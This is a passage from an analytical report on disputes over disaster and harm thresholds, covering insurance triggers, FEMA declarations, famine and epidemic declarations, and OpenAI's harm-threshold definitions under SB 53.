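Investors sometimes suspect the data even when nobody has tampered with it. In late 2010 the US insurer American Family sponsored a $100 million bond called Mariah Re, which covered losses from tornadoes and other severe thunderstorms. Its industry-loss trigger added up PCS's estimates over a year and weighted losses by location, so the result depended on where PCS located the damage as well as on how much there was.

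The following spring was one of the worst tornado seasons on record in the United States, and one tornado destroyed much of Joplin, Missouri. AIR calculated that the weighted losses had passed the point at which investors lost everything, and American Family collected the full $100 million.

The bond's issuing company sued in New York in 2013 to recover the money for investors. After contact with American Family, PCS had supplied revised information on where a storm's losses had occurred, and AIR had used it. The company argued that the contract allowed AIR to use only PCS's regular bulletins, and that investors would have kept at least some of their money if it had done so. PCS and AIR both belonged to Verisk, which made the revision look worse.

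The trial court dismissed the case in 2014 because it found that the contract permitted what AIR had done, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. The courts were not asked whether the revised figures were the best possible measure of the storm.

For investors, the case resembles Patricia, except that the revision went the other way. Both bonds relied on an outside body that corrects its figures as it learns more, as a good statistical agency should. But in the Mexican case, the Hurricane Center had no contact with the sponsor about the reading. Even an entirely proper conversation between a sponsor and the data supplier can lead to years of litigation if the contract doesn't specify who may ask for a revision.

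### Ranchers and rain gauges

The US government subsidises an insurance programme for grazing land that pays when rainfall is low. A rancher chooses two-month periods and a level of cover, such as 90% of normal rain. The programme divides the country into squares roughly 17 miles across and estimates the rain in each from nearby gauges. If the estimate falls below the chosen level, the rancher is paid. No adjuster visits the ranch, and the rancher does not have to show that any grass died.

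Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two ranchers in south-eastern Colorado, tampered with rain gauges to keep them from recording rain. In 2016 and 2017, they and others covered gauges in Colorado and Kansas, cut wires and filled instruments with silicone. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. A judge sentenced Jagers to six months in prison and Esch to two, and between them they agreed to pay about $6.6 million in restitution and civil settlements.

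The formula and the basic idea of paying for low rainfall were sound, but the programme left its rain gauges unguarded in open country, and nearby policyholders stood to gain large sums from a low reading. They could lower a reading just by putting a pan over the gauge, so only a good chance of getting caught could have deterred them.

Each estimate covers a whole square, so a blocked gauge could also produce payments for neighbours who knew nothing about the scheme. Their claims would have looked the same as the conspirators', because nobody in the programme files evidence of a loss. The technicians who maintained the gauges were best placed to notice the tampering, but they worked for the agencies that collect weather and water data, not for an insurer.

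Aircraft, satellites and weather stations all help determine the pressure inside a hurricane, but the rainfall programme sometimes depended on one or two gauges beside a field. Checking those readings against radar or a second gauge a mile away before paying would have exposed a false zero from a blocked gauge.

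## Disputes over whether an event met the definition

People who agree on almost all the facts of a disaster can still disagree about what to call it. They may argue over how many events there were, who or what caused them, or whether the body that decides has a stake in the answer. Large sums often depend on the result, but with a famine or an epidemic, the label mainly affects how quickly other countries act and whom they blame.

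### One attack or two

In July 2001 the developer Larry Silverstein, who had just won a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center, arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance "per occurrence" from some two dozen insurers. On September 11, two aircraft hit the two main towers about 17 minutes apart (Derrington, *Occurrences*). Everyone agreed that the damage far exceeded $3.5 billion. The insurers owed $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

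Only one insurer had issued a final policy by then. The others had issued binders, short temporary contracts that did not define "occurrence". The courts therefore had to work out which standard policy form each insurer had been relying on.

Silverstein's broker had sent many of the World Trade Center's insurers its own form, which treated all losses from "one cause or [...] one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, the federal appeals court held that the attacks were clearly one occurrence under those words (Walker, 2003). The insurers' own forms either left "occurrence" undefined or tied it to an "event", which they didn't define either.

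In 2004 a jury found that nine insurers and 20 Lloyd's syndicates had agreed to the broker's form, under which the World Trade Center attacks were one occurrence, so they had to pay only once. The jury found that three other insurers had not agreed to it, and six more had already conceded that it did not govern their cover. In a second phase, a jury decided that the attacks were two occurrences for these last nine insurers. Both sides appealed, arguing that such different results must be a mistake. The court upheld both verdicts in 2006 because the insurers had signed different contracts (Walker, 2006, *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*).

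The second verdict was worth up to an additional $1.1 billion to Silverstein, according to *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005). This raised his maximum payout to about $4.6 billion. Claims Journal (2006) attributes that total to the single-event verdict, but the total depends on both verdicts.

Each side had a reasonable case. The insurers argued that the attacks were one occurrence because one group had carried out one plan, while Silverstein argued that they were two because there were two aircraft, two fires and two buildings. His lawyers also had evidence about what the insurers had meant by "occurrence". Most of the insurers' forms had hours clauses, which grouped the losses from a hurricane or an earthquake but did not mention terrorism. When Allianz argued that the attacks came under "vandalism and malicious mischief", which its clause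 did mention, a judge replied that nobody would describe Pearl Harbor that way.

Before the attacks, each side would normally have wanted the opposite definition. The broker had written a broad definition to help its client, because a policyholder pays a deductible for each occurrence and most losses are well below the limit. Travelers, one of the insurers, had treated four courthouse fires set by one arsonist as four occurrences, with four deductibles, and another appeals court accepted that position on September 11, 2001.

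SB 53 also does not define "single incident." Judges interpreting the phrase could look at what legislators said, but they would have no negotiations between a buyer and a seller to examine.

### The storm that stopped being a hurricane

Many home insurance policies on the US east coast have a separate deductible for hurricanes. A homeowner normally pays the first $500 or $1,000 of damage, but a hurricane deductible is often 1% to 5% of the property's value. On a $300,000 house, 5% is $15,000 (CNNMoney, 2012). Some policies apply the hurricane deductible only if the weather service calls the storm a hurricane or issues a hurricane warning, and others only if sustained winds reach at least 74 miles per hour.

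Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey on the evening of October 29, 2012, with sustained winds of about 80 miles per hour, but the National Hurricane Center had concluded that it was no longer a hurricane. A forecaster explained in *NWS Confirms Sandy Was Not a Hurricane At Landfall* (Freedman, 2013) that a tropical storm needs a warm core, organised deep thunderstorms and no weather fronts, and that by about 5 p.m. Sandy met only the first condition. Sandy came ashore two and a half hours later as a "post-tropical cyclone".

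After Sandy, the governors of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut announced that insurers could not apply hurricane deductibles, and Maryland's regulator took the same position. Connecticut relied on the criteria in its state law (State of Connecticut, *Gov. Malloy Announces Insurers Cannot Impose Hurricane Deductibles in Connecticut*, 2012). New York's regulator said in a statement on the New York State Senate website that the deductibles did not apply because Sandy's sustained winds were below hurricane force when it reached the state.

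The final storm report complicates New York's reason. In *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Sandy*, Blake, Kimberlain and colleagues (2013) list a sustained wind of 65 knots (75 miles per hour) on a small island off Long Island about 25 minutes before Sandy lost its hurricane status. They conclude that hurricane-force winds probably reached a limited area of the coast while Sandy was still a hurricane. Such winds almost certainly occurred in New Jersey, but only after Sandy had lost that status. The storm's classification therefore protected New Jersey homeowners, and a trigger based on wind speed alone might have cost some of them thousands of dollars. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) nevertheless asked New York to base deductibles on wind speed, because homeowners found the hurricane label confusing.

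The lack of hurricane warnings also helped homeowners. Forecasters had expected Sandy to change type and issued no hurricane warnings north of North Carolina, because they feared that people would take a cancelled warning as an all-clear. The National Weather Service now keeps hurricane warnings in force after such a change. As a result, a storm like Sandy could meet a condition in an insurance policy that Sandy did not, even if the policy's wording stayed the same.

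Insurers gave the governors two answers that are hard to reconcile. Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told CNNMoney that nobody would have been charged the hurricane deductible anyway. He later said that insurers would comply, but that prices would have to rise to allow for hurricanes being "re-categorized" (Insurance Journal's *Controversy Over Deductibles May Just Be Beginning*, 2012). If the trigger had not been met, the governors' orders had cost insurers nothing. The more general objection to such orders has some force, because a governor gains popularity by telling insurers to pay, while the insurers and their future customers bear the cost.

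Senator Chuck Schumer of New York also wrote to ask the weather agency not to relabel Sandy a hurricane, and openly said he wanted to save homeowners money (Climate Central's *Senator Urges NOAA Not to Change Sandy Classification*). The agency kept its original classification, but there is no sign that his letter made a difference, since the forecasters had decided before the storm reached land.

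Sandy also led to a dispute over whether sea water counted as a flood. New Jersey's public transport agency had $400 million of cover but only $100 million for floods, and its insurers argued that the lower limit applied because the sea water in its property was a flood. The agency argued that the water was part of a "named windstorm", which most of the policies defined to include storm surge. The courts agreed with the agency because the more specific definition took priority (New Jersey Supreme Court's *New Jersey Transit Corporation v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd’s London*, 2021). Policyholders therefore won both times, with Sandy counting as a named windstorm for the agency but not as a hurricane for homeowners.

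### Why bombing victims might not want a terrorism label

Two bombs at the Boston Marathon in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 250. President Obama called the attack an act of terror, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with terrorism offences. Yet the Treasury never certified it as an act of terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

Many of the affected businesses stood to benefit from the lack of certification. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers can decline it, and their ordinary policies then often exclude losses from a certified act of terrorism. Without certification, that exclusion doesn't apply. Businesses that had bought terrorism cover could lose out, because it usually paid only if the Treasury certified the attack.

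Massachusetts businesses made 160 claims for property damage and lost trade, and fewer than 14% of them had separate terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal. Certification could therefore have helped with at most 22 claims, while an exclusion might have applied to the other 138 or more. The actual risk of losing cover was probably smaller, because some insurers chose not to apply their exclusions. Risk & Insurance's *Running for Cover* (2013) describes two damaged restaurants whose insurers did this, even though the policies excluded terrorism whether or not the Treasury certified it.

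Those who had bought terrorism cover fared worse. Perry Geyer, who owned a recording studio near the bombing sites, claimed $9,000 for cancelled sessions. His insurer refused to pay, and he dropped the cover. The owner of a print shop sued his insurer and the agent who sold him the policy for more than $1 million, saying nobody had told him about the conditions (WGBH). Hartwig responded that terrorism insurance exists for losses large enough to close a business and generally isn't meant for small claims.

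The Treasury probably could not have certified the event, because insured losses seem to have stayed well below the $5 million minimum. By January 2014 insurers had paid about $2 million on 207 claims, 96% of which were resolved. An earlier state figure was about $2.5 million. But the Treasury never gave this as its reason. It said only that the secretary had not determined that there had been an act of terrorism. Ten years later, Claims Journal (2023) wrote that the industry and the public had never learned the reason.

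The long silence left both groups of businesses uncertain about their claims. An association of corporate risk managers asked for a deadline of 60 to 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. U.S. Treasury officials resisted a rigid timetable in *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015) because the decision may depend on a police investigation into the attackers' motives. They also noted that the law doesn't define "losses", which could mean only what insurers have paid so far or could include money they have set aside for later claims. Either reading would almost certainly have given the same answer in Boston, but the choice could matter after a $4 million attack.

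Snape reports in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 that would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, starting in 2029. More attacks would then be too small to certify. Businesses without terrorism cover would mostly benefit, but those with cover that depends on certification would be paid less often.

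### Hostile or warlike action

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug maker Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance that covered all risks except those the policies excluded. In February 2018, the US and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

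The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They argued that "hostile" in its ordinary sense covers anything a state does out of ill will, including an attack by Russia's military on Ukraine. Merck replied that the exclusion applied only to armed force. Insurers had used similar wording for decades and had not rewritten it even after states began carrying out cyberattacks.

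A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not extend to an attack on a company far from any fighting and with no part in it. It therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was to hear the case, so that court never ruled on the wording.

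By then Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had stopped relying on the old wording. In August 2022 it told its members that standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023 must exclude losses from war, as well as losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies must also say how the parties will decide which state was behind an attack.

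Insurers made the change because one piece of software, unlike a factory fire, can hit thousands of customers on the same day, and the combined claims could bankrupt the insurers. Buyers worried about who would identify the attacker. Under the market's model clauses, the parties look first to the government of the country where the damaged computers are. If that government does not name an attacker, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference from other evidence. Governments often name attackers late and for diplomatic reasons, and an insurer that draws its own inference saves money if it concludes that a state was responsible.

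The new wording is clearer about cyberattacks, but its threshold, that an attack "significantly" impair the state, is also ambiguous. It would not have prevented a dispute over NotPetya, which seriously disrupted banks, transport and government offices in Ukraine. Lawyers would now argue over whether that disruption met the threshold and whether the exclusion applied to computers in New Jersey.

### Famine in Gaza

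On August 22, 2025, the IPC reported a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and said more than half a million people across the Gaza Strip were in catastrophe. Its review committee had found "reasonable evidence", the standard it uses when the data are incomplete. The two sides disputed more of the facts than in the insurance cases, but much of the argument was about which test applied.

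Teams in Gaza could not survey children's weight and height, so IPC analysts used the circumference of the upper arm. Israel accused the IPC of halving its malnutrition threshold from 30% of children to 15% to reach the result it wanted. Israel also said the analysts had used only part of the data for July, and that the full data gave a rate below 15%. It called the famine finding false, said the analysts had relied on information from Hamas, and demanded that the IPC withdraw the finding.

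The IPC replied that it had changed nothing, since 15% was already its threshold for arm measurements and analysts had used the same method in Sudan. Israel was wrong on this point, but its complaint about the July data is stronger, because the choice of weeks and clinics can determine whether a rate close to 15% reaches the threshold.

The evidence on deaths was the weakest. In an area of about a million people, the IPC's famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people each day is about 200 deaths a day. The health ministry was recording far fewer deaths from malnutrition. The committee judged that the true number had probably passed the threshold, because the system for recording deaths had largely collapsed and many people were dying at home. The IPC's rules allow the committee to infer the death rate in this way, even though it is the most serious of the three measures.

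UN agencies and Israel also disagreed about the cause. The agencies blamed Israel's restrictions on aid, while Israel blamed theft by Hamas and the UN's failure to distribute supplies that had already crossed the border. The IPC's definition does not require analysts to say who is responsible for a famine, but the finding had legal implications. The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister in 2024 on charges that included starvation as a method of war.

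A ceasefire began in October 2025, and more food reached Gaza. On December 19 the IPC reported that no part of the territory was still in famine, but it classified the whole territory as phase 4, Emergency. Israel's foreign ministry presented this as an admission that there was no famine. The UN said that better access to food had pushed the famine back. The December data could not settle the argument about August, because access to food had changed in between.

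### The Ebola alarm of 2014

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to the WHO in March 2014, and the disease soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the outbreak was out of control. The WHO declared an international emergency on August 8, after 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths, and the outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

Critics could argue that the outbreak met the legal definition of an international emergency by June. Internal emails the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June but regarded it as a last resort. They worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

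An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the WHO's delay in declaring an emergency had been unjustifiable. The WHO's defenders could point out that it had sent experts from the start and that a declaration brings no money. The worry about economic damage was also justified. After the declaration in August, dozens of countries restricted travel or trade with the region against the WHO's advice, which made it harder to get staff and supplies in. But the declaration also attracted political attention, which the response had badly needed in June.

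The panel also criticised the lack of any option between a full emergency and no declaration, and recommended an intermediate alert. A director-general who can only declare a full emergency, and expects that to provoke travel bans, has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. An intermediate alert would let the WHO warn governments sooner, with less at stake. But governments might impose bans in response to that too, or officials might use it to put off a full declaration.

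The complaint returned in January 2020, when the WHO's committee on the new coronavirus split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and the WHO did not declare one until a week later. While negotiating the 2024 amendments, governments discussed an early alert but dropped it. They instead added a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one, so the first formal alarm is still all-or-nothing.

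### When the decider has something to lose

Disputes can still arise when the people deciding have no stake in the outcome. The World Trade Center jurors had nothing to gain either way, but the case still took five years. Their independence helped the verdict last, because the losing side had to challenge the reasoning and could not simply accuse the other side of buying the verdict.

The Treasury had little money at stake in Boston. Losses were far below the $100 million at which federal payments could then begin, so the government would have paid nothing even if the Treasury had certified the event. But the Treasury also faced no penalty for staying silent while shop owners waited to learn whether their policies covered them. A deadline would have been useful even though the Treasury was neutral.

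The WHO was in a more difficult position because it needed the cooperation of the governments that a declaration would hurt. Raising the alarm early would harm the organisation immediately, while most of the harm from a late alarm fell on people in West Africa. An AI developer that rates its own model is in a similar position.

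## Statistical studies and audits of thresholds in use

Researchers need many decisions made under the same rule to learn how often a threshold fails, since a single dispute can only show how it fails. US disaster declarations suit this kind of study because FEMA compares the damage with a published figure, but the president is free to decide either way. Favouritism should appear as decisions that the damage doesn't explain.

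### Elections and disaster aid

Garrett and Sobel (2003), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, tested whether politics influenced federal disaster relief in the 1990s. They used private insurance claims and Red Cross assistance to control for the actual size of each state's disasters. States that mattered more to the president's re-election still received more disaster declarations, and states with members of Congress on the committees that oversee FEMA received more money. Using their model, they attributed nearly half of all disaster relief to politics.

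That estimate depends on how well they measured need. Insurance claims and Red Cross help mostly reflect damage to homes and businesses, while much of FEMA's money repairs roads, bridges and water systems. If politically important states happened to suffer more of that public damage, the model would have wrongly counted the resulting aid as favouritism.

In *Political Disaster*, Reeves (2011) studied presidential disaster declarations from 1981 to 2004 and found that a closely contested state could expect twice as many as a safe one. The difference appeared only after the Stafford Act of 1988 widened the president's powers, which suggests that discretion mattered. Presidents also had a motive to use that discretion, because Reeves estimated that one declaration gained them more than a percentage point of the vote in the state.

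But governors could produce some of this pattern by applying more readily in contested states. Approval rates leave out disasters for which the governor didn't apply. For example, the governor of Mississippi refused to request FEMA's help after floods in June 2021 damaged more than 500 homes, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

Schneider and Kunze's *Disastrous Discretion* better separates need from politics by studying hurricanes, since politicians can't control where a hurricane lands. It found no political bias in disaster declarations after very strong or very weak hurricanes between 1965 and 2018. After medium-strength hurricanes, areas run by the president's own party received up to twice as many declarations as other areas. The bias explained about 10% of relief spending, far less than Garrett and Sobel's estimate.

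FEMA's records also suggest that politics mattered mainly in doubtful cases. Frank (2026), in *It’s three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding*, reviewed records back to 2007 and found that, until 2025, presidents had approved every request for public repairs when the damage exceeded FEMA's threshold. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, told him that the agency's recommendations followed the threshold "about 100 percent of the time". For those 18 years, exceeding the threshold seems to have guaranteed approval, though presidents could still favour a state whose damage fell short.

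### A denial above the threshold

That guarantee ended on April 11, 2025, when President Trump refused aid to Washington state for storms and floods the previous November. FEMA had documented $34 million of damage, more than twice the state's threshold of $14.5 million. Less than a month earlier, he had approved aid for Oklahoma, where estimated damage of $7,532,751 exceeded that state's threshold by less than $40,000.

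By March 2026, President Trump had denied nine requests for public repair aid that met the threshold, according to Frank. Six came from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, two from states with divided representation, and one from Republican-led Nebraska. The Associated Press separately analyzed requests since 1989 in *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (MPR News, 2026). Both analyses found that Democratic states fared worse, though they group states differently and found gaps of different sizes.

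| Requests during Trump's second term | Democratic states approved | Republican states approved |
|---|---|---|
| By governor and both senators, to March 2026 (Frank) | 23% | 89% |
| By governor, to July 2026 (MPR News) | About 60% | 80% |
| By the state's 2024 presidential vote, to July 2026 (MPR News) | Less than half | More than three-quarters |

In his first term, Trump approved 93% of disaster requests from Democratic-led states and 89% from Republican-led ones, with states classified by the party of their governor and senators. Every earlier president since Reagan had approved at least 67% of requests from Democratic-led states.

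The 23% approval rate comes from a small sample. Frank counted ten denials for Democratic-led states, which implies about 13 requests and three approvals. Chance is still a poor explanation, because if each request had an independent 67% chance of approval, three or fewer of 13 would be approved only about once in 660 tries.

A more serious alternative explanation is a policy of declaring fewer disasters. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, saw the denials as part of an effort to cut disaster spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, drafted a memo in the month of the Washington denial that proposed raising the indicator by 400%. Washington's threshold would then have been $72.5 million, and its request would have failed regardless of party.

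But the president doesn't seem to have applied that standard consistently. In September 2025 he announced $5.7 million of aid for Kansas, a state of about 2.9 million people. Kansas's threshold was roughly $5.6 million under the existing indicator and would have been about $28 million under the higher one. A general policy of restraint also doesn't explain why Republican-led states were approved as often as in his first term.

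The president's posts announcing aid for Tennessee, Alaska and Missouri mentioned his election victories there, which is further evidence of favouritism. The White House denies any politicisation and says he reviews requests more thoroughly than earlier presidents did. He may lawfully consider matters that the indicator leaves out, such as a state's financial reserves. But the administration has explained its refusals only by saying that aid "is not warranted", so nobody can check whether it applied the same reasons to similar states. A FEMA spokesperson gave no explanation for the latest refusal of aid to Illinois, Szalinski reported.

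Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to count how often presidents followed FEMA's recommendations between 2016 and 2026. Those figures would show whether the agency had changed its advice or the president had begun to overrule it, but not his motive in a particular case. A statistical gap between parties can reveal unequal treatment across many requests, but an official with broad discretion can nearly always find a lawful reason to refuse any one of them.

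### An indicator left to age

Inflation eroded FEMA's per capita indicator long before anyone overrode it. The indicator stayed at $1 from 1986 to 1999 while consumer prices rose by 51%, so it lost about a third of its purchasing power. FEMA later called this a 51% loss, confusing the rise in prices with the fall in the dollar's value. The annual adjustments since 1999 started from $1, so they have not made up for the earlier loss. The indicator was $1.11 in fiscal 2004, according to FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*.

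GAO's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012) calculated the effect of the freeze. The indicator was $1.35 at the time. It would have been $2.07 if FEMA had adjusted it for inflation since 1986, and $3.57 if it had kept pace with personal income, the basis for the original dollar. GAO also compared the adjusted figures with FEMA's expected spending on each of the 508 declarations for public repairs from fiscal years 2004 to 2011. About 127 disasters (25%) would have fallen below the inflation-adjusted indicator, and about 224 (44%) below the income-adjusted one.

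These percentages don't show how many states would have gone without aid, because presidents could have declared some of the disasters anyway, and officials facing a higher threshold might have looked harder for eligible damage. The percentage also nearly doubles depending on whether the threshold is adjusted for prices or income. Adjusting for prices keeps the same amount of damage eligible year after year, while adjusting for income means a richer state must pay for more of its own repairs. Since the law concerns disasters beyond a state's capabilities, adjusting for income seems more appropriate, and a direct measure of capacity seems better still. GAO suggested total taxable resources, which measures all the income a state could tax.

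In 2016 and 2017, FEMA tried to act on the audit by proposing a "disaster deductible". Each state would have had to cover a minimum amount before FEMA paid for permanent repairs, and could have reduced that amount by buying insurance or protecting buildings in advance. FEMA withdrew the plan after objections. In 2020 it proposed to correct the indicator for the inflation it had left out and adjust each state's figure for its taxable resources. Critics said this would disadvantage some communities, and FEMA never completed the rule.

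The next attempts were the 2025 memo and the plan from Trump's FEMA Review Council to go from $1.94 to $2.99. Each proposal came with an estimate of how it would have affected past disasters:

| Proposal | Change in the indicator | Estimated effect on past disasters |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA, 2020 | Up 2% to 149%, depending on the state | 27% fewer declarations for public repairs, 2008–2017 |
| FEMA memo, April 2025 | Up 400% | 53 of 76 disasters from 2024 (70%) would have fallen short |
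| FEMA Review Council, May 2026 | Up 54% | 29% of disasters from 2012 to 2025 would have fallen short |

The last estimate comes from the council's own report, which Michigan Public quotes in *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). The advocacy group Sabotaging Our Safety used the same figure in a critique of the plan, according to CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. The estimate fits well with the 2012 audit, in which a correction of almost the same size excluded 25% of an earlier set of disasters.

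The federal savings would be much smaller than these percentages suggest. The American Planning Association reports that the council's change would have removed about 16 declarations and $113 million of federal spending a year. That sum is less than half a percent of the roughly $30 billion that FEMA's programme for public repairs pays out annually. Moving the threshold changes the number of declarations a great deal because small disasters are common, but it changes spending much less because a few huge catastrophes account for most of the cost. Losing aid could still be severe for a small county with a washed-out bridge. FEMA would gain staff time for larger disasters, which may matter more to it than the money.

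GAO and FEMA have also argued that generous aid discourages states from preparing for disasters. Economic theory predicts this moral hazard, and Hamilton made the same argument to Congress. But the estimates in the table only count how many past disasters would have fallen below a higher threshold, so they don't show whether states with higher thresholds buy more insurance or build stronger bridges.

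FEMA had issued no final rule by May 2026, 14 years after the audit, according to GAO. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration could change the criteria by executive action, so the delay is hard to blame on Congress. A more likely reason is that the change would reduce every state's chance of aid, while the savings would be spread across all federal taxpayers.

Even the current threshold is slightly unclear. Duffy and Sloan, in *FEMA Review Council Report*, report that FEMA told the *New York Times* more than a week before the council reported that it had already adjusted the threshold for inflation. Yet according to PolicyRisk, the official figure for October was $2.01, just the usual annual increase, 3.4% on $1.94. If FEMA now recommends against aid for states that exceed $2.01 but fall short of a higher unpublished figure, governors can no longer tell from the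 published figure whether to apply. Miller (2026), in *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters*, reports that Hamilton, who has returned to run the agency, told state officials in October that changes could begin "in the next six months".

FEMA dealt faster with another outdated set of figures. Its guidance for states seeking help for households included a table of approval rates based on requests from 2008 to 2016. GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2025) found that data from 2020 to 2023 would have given higher rates at every level of damage relative to a state's capacity. A governor who relied on the old table might have decided not to apply when the real chances were good. FEMA published new figures by February 2026, nine months after the audit, and promised to update them every October. It probably acted faster partly because correcting the table didn't make any state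 less likely to get aid.

The indicator became a worse measure of need even though nobody manipulated it, because inflation allows smaller and smaller events to meet a fixed dollar threshold. Annual indexing prevents further erosion, but someone still has to check whether the starting figure was right.

### Crowding at the line

Oklahoma's narrow success in 2025 looks like an example of the clustering that theory predicts on the profitable side of a sharp threshold, but one case doesn't establish a pattern. Even a large cluster just above FEMA's threshold could form without anyone inflating the damage, because state and federal officials, who assess it together, have little reason to keep inspecting once their total passes the threshold.

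The federal flood insurance programme has a similar threshold that homeowners want to stay below. Towns in the programme must treat a building in a flood zone as substantially damaged if repairs would cost at least 50% of its market value before the damage. The owner then has to bring the building up to current flood standards, which often means raising the house.

If a house is worth $200,000 without its land and repairs would cost $98,000, the owner can simply make them. If repairs would cost $102,000, the damage is 51% of the value and the owner may have to spend another $100,000 on raising the house. An inspector could remove that obligation by lowering the repair estimate by $3,000. An appraiser could also remove it by valuing the house before the damage at $210,000, which would put the damage below 49%.

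After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many homeowners in New Orleans asked the city to reduce damage ratings that had put their houses above 50%, and officials often agreed. The officials had good reason to revise some ratings, because inspectors had assessed thousands of houses in a hurry. But they were also dealing with residents who wanted to go home and could not afford to raise their houses. A reduction from 52% to 49% would look the same in the city's records whether an official was correcting a mistake or doing a favour.

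Homeowners can also avoid the rule by repairing without a permit. In 2024 FEMA threatened to withdraw flood insurance discounts from communities in Lee County, Florida, over unpermitted work and poor records after Hurricane Ian. Other owners may want a higher rating, either to qualify for a government buyout or because owners with federal flood insurance can claim up to $30,000 towards meeting the standards if their house is substantially damaged. A citywide distribution of ratings would mix these groups.

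The flood cases are good evidence that people contest ratings near a sharp line, as theory predicts, but weaker evidence of how much they cheat. The clearest statistical example of crowding comes from Colombia's welfare system, where families qualified for benefits if they scored below 47 on a poverty score from 0 to 100. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp excess of families just under the line appeared when local officials received the scoring formula. The excess was larger in places with closely fought mayoral elections.

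The timing makes this much stronger evidence than a cluster alone, because honest rounding or a quirk in the questionnaire should have produced the same cluster before officials knew the formula. Researchers could test the flood rule similarly by comparing inspectors' first and final ratings and checking whether reductions were unusually common just above 50%. A second inspection by someone from outside the town would help separate corrections from favours.

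### How far payouts miss losses

Index insurance largely avoids this problem but introduces basis risk, which researchers have measured by comparing payouts with the losses of families and farms.

*Index Insurance Quality and Basis Risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016) used repeated surveys of herding households in northern Kenya to measure how much risk their livestock insurance removed. The insurance paid when the predicted share of livestock dying in an area, estimated from satellite images of vegetation, exceeded 15%. It reduced the risk from severe losses that neighbours suffered together by an average of 63%, but insured households still kept an average of 69% of their total risk from severe losses.

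The difference comes from losses, such as those from disease or predators, that affect one herd and not the next. A better satellite formula could reduce the remaining error in predicting an area's losses, but no area-wide index can show that a particular family's goats have died. The surveys covered only a few years in one dry region, and the balance between shared and individual losses could be quite different among crop farmers.

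*Weather Based Crop Insurance in India* (Clarke, Mahul, Rao and Verma, 2012) compared payouts under weather policies in one Indian state with average harvests in the same areas and found only a weak relationship. A farmer in an area that lost its entire crop had about a one-in-three chance of receiving nothing. Because the study used area averages, it could not measure the losses on individual farms that mattered so much in Kenya.

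In Clarke's theoretical example, where the most cautious buyers wanted very little cover, the index also missed one in three losses. That error rate was therefore realistic for at least some policies on sale. The Indian programme still covered more than nine million farmers, but this is poor evidence of demand because the government subsidised the premiums and many farmers had to take the insurance to get a loan.

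Voluntary purchases are a better test. Giné, Townsend and Vickery (2008), in *Patterns of Rainfall Insurance Participation in Rural India*, found that few households bought an early rainfall policy and that cautious households were less likely to buy it. Both findings agree with the theory, but the effect of caution was concentrated among households that did not know the company selling the policy. Many of them may have doubted that the company would pay even if the rains failed. Basis risk and distrust both make insurance seem risky to a cautious farmer, and the survey could not fully separate their effects.

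## Harm thresholds in AI company policies and AI laws

GAO could test FEMA's threshold against hundreds of past disasters. There is no similar record for testing AI harm thresholds, so for now the best evidence about them is their wording. Laws, and the documents that companies write to comply with them, mostly use thresholds of 50 or 100 people harmed and $1 billion in damage. The companies' voluntary policies tend to set much higher thresholds, starting at thousands of deaths, or give no number.

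### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI now has a definition of each sort. The higher one, in the Preparedness Framework, starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the newer threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money.

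OpenAI says the newer document covers what the law requires, while the older one reflects the company's own evolving practice and may therefore define catastrophe differently. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

The newer framework has a lower harm threshold, but its capability tiers are almost word for word the same as the old ones. The capability thresholds ought to be lower too, since a model that can help kill 60 people is presumably less capable than one that can help kill 6,000. For biology and chemistry, Tier 2 repeats the old High threshold and Tier 3 repeats the old Critical threshold. The cyber tiers do the same, apart from a few added words about small organisations.

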